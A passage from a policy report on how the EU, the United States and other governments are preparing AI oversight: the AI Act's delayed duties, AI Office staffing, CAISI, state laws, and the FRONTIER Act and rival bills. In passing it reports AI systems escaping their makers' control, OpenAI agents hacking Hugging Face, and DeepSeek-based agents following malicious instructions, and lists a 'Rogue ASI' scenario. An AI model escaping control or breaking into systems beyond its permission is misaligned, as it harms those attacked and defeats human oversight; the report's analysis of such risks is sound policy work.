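Most companies with a high-risk use will assess their own systems. The maker of the recruitment software would check it, declare that it complies, and face inspectors only afterwards. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an approved outside assessor, which European law calls a notified body. The X-ray company would go to the notified body that already certifies its device, which would include the AI requirements in that assessment.

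Missing standards create more work for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer certify itself if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement. Until these exist, it has to use a notified body.

A notified body must in turn show a national authority that it is competent to assess AI. The Omnibus lets a firm seek this approval under both the AI Act and product law with a single application, and lists the categories of AI it can apply to assess. One category is emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", for which evaluators have few settled methods.

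As a stopgap, bodies approved under product law may also assess AI if they meet certain conditions, and they must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months. If so, it would end about six months before the duties for products begin, and would help only manufacturers that want a certificate early. The article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power.

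Many governments also missed the deadline for naming their national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus passed, found that only a few of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their official contact point. It listed Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, plus three countries whose decisions were not yet final.

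| What the rules depend on | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
| Harmonised standards | August 2025 | First ones expected in 2026, with the Commission's review to follow |
| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Several countries had still not named all of theirs in summer 2026 |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | August 2025 | Draft in September 2025, no final version by summer 2026 |
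| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Draft in May 2026 |

### The postponement and its critics

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have made the dates conditional. Duties for high-risk uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and duties for products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The proposal worked somewhat like a capability threshold, except that the trigger was the readiness of the standards.

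Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and kept the two final dates. Companies now know when the duties start, but the law makes no provision for standards being late again. If they are, the EU would have to pass another amendment to move the dates, and this amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force even though everyone was in a hurry.

In the preamble, legislators blame the delay on late standards and guidance and on member states that had not set up their authorities or assessment systems. They say this made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the added costs of keeping the August 2026 date would have outweighed the benefits. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reprints a statement in which Parliament's negotiators said they wanted to prevent legal uncertainty.

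In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was changing so quickly, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties. The delay adds 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 for products. During that time, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the Act's testing and documentation requirements.

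A high-risk system that was on the market before the new date remains exempt from the Act unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that first sells its recruitment software in November 2027 could still sell the same version in 2035 without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline. The exemption matters more for a device that stays the same for ten years than for software its makers rebuild every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

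By the summer of 2026 the EU had little choice but to delay the duties. If they had started on time, companies would have had to guess what "accurate" or "robust" required, and in some countries no authority could have told them whether they were right. Legislators had made the mistake earlier, when they set the date without knowing how long the standards would take.

The standards could also arrive too late for the new dates. The original plan gave companies a year between the standards being ready and the duties taking effect. To give them a year before 2 December 2027, the standards would have had to be ready at the start of December 2026, but the Commission expected only the first of them that year. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before companies with high-risk uses need it.

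The Omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Which duties apply now

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulative AI, social scoring and similar practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 |
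| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk products | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

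Some critics doubt that the labelling rules address the real harm. Joe McNamee of the research group EU DisinfoLab told Tech Policy Press that a fake image can work as propaganda even on people who know AI made it (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but sources disagree about when this duty starts. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the same month. The Commission's document predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Read literally, the Act has required these reports since August 2026.

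The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, updated after the Omnibus, does not list incident reporting among the rules that authorities began enforcing in August. This may be because the article that defines a high-risk system is among those postponed, so until December 2027 no system formally belongs to the category whose providers must report incidents. The Act also exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new date, unless their makers significantly change them afterward. Article 73, which requires incident reporting, is therefore probably in force but binds almost nobody yet. A company with a serious incident would still be wise to ask its national authority, if one has been designated, whether it must report.

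A separate article already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025.

### Why the rules for general-purpose models came sooner

The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which it treats as a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then tell the Commission about the model, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

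A number like this goes out of date. Negele and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. If those rates have held in the two years since the Act took effect, the largest training runs have grown 25-fold. A developer could also match a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 with a ninth as many:

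10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

A model as dangerous as those the legislators had in mind could therefore fall well below the threshold.

The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate individual models that fall below the threshold. When progress is unpredictable, these powers are more suitable than a threshold that only a new law can change, though the Commission still has to notice that the threshold is out of date.

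A code of practice serves the purpose that standards serve for high-risk systems. Signing it is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, but developers may rely on it to show that they comply. It came out ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties began. Even so, most of the relevant developers signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

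Counting from August 2024, the duties for general-purpose models took 12 months to apply and 24 to become enforceable. The duties for high-risk uses will have taken 40 months and those for products 48. The model rules were easier to prepare because they concern a small number of companies and one enforcer, the Commission's AI Office. The rules for high-risk uses and products need a committee to agree on tests for everything from exam software to medical scanners, and 27 governments to appoint inspectors. The code also lets developers decide much of what counts as an acceptable risk, which makes it quicker to write than a technical standard but harder to enforce.

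### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks these powers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Developers must also notify the office when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can learn of a model before the public does. The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it had already been holding for a year when its powers took effect.

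The Omnibus also made the office responsible for supervising many AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its officials may enter a company's premises, copy records and question staff. However, they may enter only premises in the EU, and most of the leading laboratories are in California.

The AI Office's staff has grown more slowly than its responsibilities. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 employees when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Seven months later it had about 85, of whom some 30 worked on the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Voss wanted more than 200. The office passed 140 in 2026, about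 two years late. By then over 40 people worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to the Commission's reply to a member of Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 staff.

The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff. In May 2026, a month after the institute tested GPT-5.5, the Commission was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their latest models, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Since August the Commission has been able to require access, but it still needs people who can run the tests. It can bring in outside experts, though Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns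 that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

The office also has some scientific help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, whose work includes model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The panel advises part-time, so it cannot replace a permanent testing team.

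The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To get there from 36, the office would have to add about three a month, roughly the rate at which its entire staff has grown since late 2024. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources" but specifies no amount and leaves the matter to the ordinary budget.

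### If human-level AI arrives early or late

If Kokotajlo's August forecast is right and an automated coder exists in the spring of 2028, the duties for high-risk uses would be a few months old and those for products would not have started. The office's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for a system that can speed up AI research, would have been in force for more than a year and a half. The main limit on those powers would be how few people were able to use them. The Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might escape many of the duties.

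If human-level AI arrives in 2050, a delay of 16 months will hardly matter, because by then JTC 21 will have revised its standards several times and notified bodies will have had two decades of practice. On that timeline, the Omnibus postponed the rules that can most easily wait, since the need for them grows with adoption. This partly justifies the decision, but it does little for people whom high-risk systems already assess.

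### The proposed AGI Preparedness Report

No date in the Act or the Omnibus reflects the forecast by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, of when AI will approach human reasoning, which is one of the earliest from any political leader. In a 2025 speech that Negele and colleagues quote, she said officials had expected this around 2050 when they negotiated the current EU budget, and now expected it "already next year".

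*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which Negele and colleagues published in December 2025, is more cautious. They describe human-level AI arriving between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, as one plausible scenario, not a precise forecast. They base this range on growth in computing power, data and efficiency, and see no sign that this growth will slow sharply before 2030. They also note weaknesses in AI systems at the time, such as inventing facts and failing at simple visual reasoning.

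Negele and colleagues argue that Europe is unprepared for this. It has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% for the United States, and its models are six to twelve months behind the American and Chinese ones. It has no leading developer of its own, so it often depends on outsiders to learn what the newest systems can do. Negele and colleagues describe the AI Office as comparatively well staffed but limited by a focused mandate and a small budget. National governments hold many of the relevant powers, including defence and intelligence.

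They propose that von der Leyen commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone with high political standing and technical credibility would lead a small expert team, deliver the report within about six months and present it to the EU's national leaders. It would cover how Europe can gain from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how Europe can support international stability. It would also set out which tasks belong to the EU and which to member states.

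A preparedness report would cost little, be useful on any timeline, and could give 27 governments a common set of assumptions, which they now lack. Negele and colleagues say that premature investment could be as damaging as failing to secure access to AI, so they want the analysis to come before the spending. But new laws would take much longer than the report. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. If it received the report in mid-2027 and proposed a law immediately, the same pace would bring enforcement in late 2032, two years after the start of the range that Negele and colleagues consider plausible. The Commission could hire extra staff for the AI Office without a new law, and could start before the report is written.

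### The envoy's 12 to 18 months

On 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up. His warning was about industry and was not a forecast of AGI. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he wrote in the blueprint he gave von der Leyen that Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it if it builds momentum within that period. He had planned an ordinary report for March 2027 but decided AI was moving too fast to wait.

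Snabe wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to rise from under 5% to 15% by 2030. He also recommends a European chip-design company, European models for research and cybersecurity, and wider use of AI in six sectors, including health and transport. He called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment as well, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

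His window closes between the end of November 2027 and the end of May 2028. The duties for high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, and notified bodies have until late January 2028 just to apply for approval. Even with simpler paperwork, a hospital supplier that wants a certificate within his deadline will need an assessor approved for AI and a finished standard to be assessed against.

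## Federal testing, state laws and rival bills in the United States

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could examine their models more easily than European officials can. But the federal testing body has a budget of $10 million a year and no legal powers. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed their own bills on frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed federal rules that would override much of this state legislation.

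### The federal testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that Britain made its taskforce permanent. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and does not regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

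Like the British institute, CAISI depends on developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. No act of Congress established the centre, so the administration can reorganise or close it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

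The centre has about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for and what happened

Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons development, assess Chinese models, and publish guidance to help other agencies run their own evaluations. In September 2025 the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

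The centre lost much of its leadership in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also left. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

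Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

The administration has also changed its attitude to the most powerful models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that IAPP's *A View from DC* describes as a pivot towards overseeing them, at least on national security. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The White House has not said how it will check compliance. In September it also asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

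Britain needed three years to assemble about a hundred technical specialists, but a testing body can lose its most experienced people in a few months. Forecasts of lead times usually do not account for such losses. The United States may be further from a working evaluation service now than when the Action Plan came out, although the models have improved a great deal since.

### Planning exercises

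A RAND exercise shows why a government would want such a service in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the president. They first learn from American intelligence that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company reports crossing a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

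The players had to decide whether to believe both claims. China's schedule implied a certain pace of AI progress, and the company stood to gain from being believed. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

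The disagreement over timelines therefore continued even after a company had announced AGI. A game like this can show what information the players lacked, but not which response would work. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the company's lead would last. METR needed more than two months inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to estimate how fast its models were improving, but a president in the game's situation might have only days.

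The Federation of American Scientists heard a similar range of views on timelines at a meeting of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that some people expect AGI within this decade, sceptics expect it in ten to twenty years, and others think the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' attention now. Participants broadly agreed that this uncertainty was a reason to plan early. They favoured "no-regrets" preparations, which the federation developed into policy options that include independent government testing, war games and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

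Participants also wanted to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, because academic test scores are weak evidence of strategic risk. The federation doesn't estimate what its options would cost or how long they would take to set up, so a budget official could not rank them. Its partner in the project, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI development and helped pay for the work.

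The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave CAISI the largest role. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommended building the capacity to notice new risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents. CNAS wanted CAISI to lead on AI risks across the government, with enough money to do so. It expected companies to share less voluntarily as the disadvantages of openness grew, and advised officials to prepare a plan to require testing and information-sharing if that happened. It argued that this would also protect the industry, since a disaster could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

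CNAS published its advice in November 2025. A year later, the centre it wanted to lead federal AI policy had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, a company must publish a report on it. A company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

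SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. It could start so soon because leading developers already published similar frameworks and the state did not have to license or train anybody. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills, finds that, in general, the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law were modest and matched what companies already did.

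New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, about a year after Governor Hochul signed it. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither California nor New York has a body like the AI Security Institute that can independently check a developer's claims. In California, companies send their reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law for up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would probably learn of a false report only from an employee or after an accident. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which already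 supervises banks and insurers. The department is better suited to the role because it is used to examining companies that would prefer to keep information confidential, but the new office will have to hire people who understand frontier models. Illinois chose a third approach in SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This matters a great deal if human-level AI arrives early, because it informs officials about systems the public may never see, including those that do AI research. However, if a company is improving its models twice as fast as before, three months will bring as much progress as six months used to. The office also has no staff who could tell whether the summaries are right.

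If human-level AI is decades away, the two laws will have imposed little burden and given regulators a long record of incidents to learn from. They are close to no-regret measures, but they don't let officials stop a release.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It followed their much broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

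The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size and adds duties at each level. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report on new models and critical safety incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, must publish a safety framework and pay an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. If a developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI and had revenue above $5 billion over the same period, an "independent verification organisation" must also judge whether its framework is good enough. This review covers models the company uses only internally as well.

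Only the verification organisations would need a licence, issued by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary would have to revoke it if an organisation lost its independence or if progress in AI made its methods obsolete. The second ground is a sensible response to uncertain timelines because verifiers would have to keep their methods up to date without anyone having to predict when AI will advance. Verifiers would report at least every six months and would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

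Verifiers may find it hard to agree on which precautions are good enough. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Two verifiers with different views about AI could therefore agree on every test result for a model and still reach opposite conclusions.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.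 The company could demand a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The bill would also close the gap in SB 53 over stolen model weights. Companies would have to report any unauthorised access to the weights, and any loss of control over a model, within 72 hours, even if no harm resulted.

### How long the federal machinery would take

The Under Secretary would have 180 days, or about six months, to write the licensing rules. The largest companies would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence to hire one, and that verifier would have up to six months to report. The longest time from enactment to the first report is therefore

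months = 6 + L + 12 + 6 = 24 + L

where L is the time between the rules and the first licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and licensing took six months, the first report could arrive as late as January 2030. If licensing took 18 months, roughly what UKAS needed to accredit its first certifier for an AI management standard, it could be January 2031. Companies might hire verifiers sooner than the law requires, but the Under Secretary could also miss the first deadline.

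The other parts would start earlier, with incident reporting beginning around the end of 2027 and the annual audits by July 2028. The bill does not appear to make the secretary wait for any of this before issuing an emergency order, so the government could have the power to stop a model more than two years before it had licensed experts to judge whether stopping it was justified.

If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, licensed verification would start too late to examine the first AI systems that take over AI research, and the emergency power would have to be enough by itself. If human-level AI arrives in the mid-2030s or later, verifiers would have several years of practice by then, and the bill would be close to ideal.

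The deadlines also depend on an office with the staff to meet them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary. The bill authorises no general funding, gives no special powers to hire technical staff, and does not mention CAISI. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's present budget, and let the government pay experts above the normal scale. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would have licensed the verifiers under that draft. Congress could restore the funding without changing anything else, and this would do more than any other amendment to make the deadlines believable.

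### For and against the bill

Some supporters like the bill because it does not write a particular test into law. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that it deals with the threat from the most capable models while leaving room for methods to change. Fathom, which supports independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods because those that perform poorly can lose their licences. Others support the bill because they want a single national standard. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, prefers a national standard to a patchwork of fifty state laws, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

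That standard is also the main reason for caution, because it would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The sponsors cite SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of such laws. If those laws lapsed as soon as Congress acted, companies might go up to a year without a legal duty to publish a safety framework, until the federal duty began. LawAI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to leave more to the states and give federal officials stronger powers.

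The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers could train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. US officials, unlike the European Commission, would need a new law to cover those models.

The July incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, came too late to influence the bill. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House energy and commerce committee that month.

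### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
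|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Outside organisations that the developer hires | Outside organisations that the developer may pay |
| Licence | Required for those that assess the largest developers | None; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Harm that justifies a block | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary, with review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
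| Who can update the rules | Officials, by regulation | Congress only |
| Time until evaluations | Two to three and a half years for licensed assessments | Probably shorter, since nobody has to issue licences |
| Status | In committee in September 2026 | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised revisions |

Critics object most to the evaluators and the court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the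 advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, and the testing centre's staff now reportedly answer to the White House, so the president could use an emergency order to punish a company he dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft reflects the experience of a company that the executive branch has already targeted. But the FRONTIER Act protects somewhat against such abuse, because its orders expire and the secretary must defend them. If a model really could help kill people within a week, it is safer to suspend it before the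 dispute is settled.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. These dangers matter most if human-level AI arrives early, and evaluators could start work soon after the law took effect. But the draft would never let officials set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so the rules would stay the same until Congress passed another law. Such fixed rules suit slow progress, but Anthropic's own co-founder, Jack Clark, has said that full recursive self-improvement might come next year. The draft would make more sense with an expiry date, which would force Congress to return to it.

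After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the promised revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

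Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take the early forecasts most seriously. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A system with any of those traits would be illegal even if an evaluator considered it safe, whereas the other two proposals would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of serious harm.

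Supporters of a ban would answer that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so there is no point in licensing people to inspect one. If such a system could exist by 2028, a ban is also the only one of the three proposals designed to prevent companies from building it. If it is 25 years away, the country would give up a generation of medical and scientific progress to avoid a danger that better safety methods might have removed by then. Opponents also say the definition is far too broad. The magazine Reason gave its November 2026 article the title *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*

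A ban would still require testing. Someone, presumably the new department, would have to determine whether a model had a forbidden trait, and companies would have a strong incentive to hide it. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and had it running within about four months, but it did so by merging 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have little to absorb besides CAISI, so the pause might begin years before the government could verify that companies were observing it, particularly inside their own laboratories.

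The bill has not become law. In November, Casar described a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. That Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse then. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

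## Assurance planning in Canada, Australia and Singapore

Congress's decisions about frontier AI will also affect Canada, Australia and Singapore, which use the same American models. All three have small testing budgets, and a leading developer could leave any one of these markets without losing many customers.

Canada, Australia and Singapore each have to decide which parts of AI assurance to build themselves, which to share with other countries and which to leave to them. A test for dangerous biological knowledge costs about as much to develop in Ottawa as in London, and a model will get the same result in both cities, so there is little point in developing it twice. Other tests have to be developed locally, such as those that check whether a model's safeguards work in Tamil or whether an agent can break into the national tax system. Each country also needs people who can interpret foreign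 test results and tell ministers whether to believe them. It needs its own legal powers too, because a British finding does not let an Australian official stop a sale in Australia.

A government that expects human-level AI by 2028 has more reason to rely on an ally's evaluation results, because training its own evaluators takes years, while two governments can agree to exchange results within months. A government that expects it in 2050 has time to build its own capacity, and there are more years in which an ally could withdraw its help.

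### Canada's scenario exercise

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what advanced AI could mean for national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, hosted the meeting with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios and the discussion.

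The scenarios combine three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations. Three of those five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive work.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who controls the most advanced AI |
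|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Only slightly better than in 2026 | Many companies in many countries |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at a growing share of computer work, but short of AGI | Many companies and countries, with some risk of losing control |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | Two or more companies or governments |
| Hyperpower | ASI | One company or government |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Nobody |

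The British government's set of scenarios for the same year has only one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. The Canadian organisers favoured extreme cases because they considered them harder to handle and more neglected. They also left out any scenario in which AI reaches human level by 2030 and stays there for a while, because they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. Some forecasters think shortages of hardware or ideas could hold AI at that level for years. The omission is serious for assurance because evaluators would be testing human-level systems during that period and might still be able to understand the results.

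Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for AGI or ASI to arrive within five years, and mention that it could take as little as one or two. They argue that even a 5% chance of this happening within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, though they don't say that it is likely.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort the possible responses into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which prevent the worst outcome in a particular one. The first group includes incident monitoring, whistleblower protection and stronger cyber defences. The second includes emergency "kill switches" and an agreement that could stop anyone in the world from creating ASI. Governments would normally carry out the first group and keep the second ready in case they needed it. They think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, because a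 bet that takes years to prepare won't help if governments start on it only when the danger is visible.

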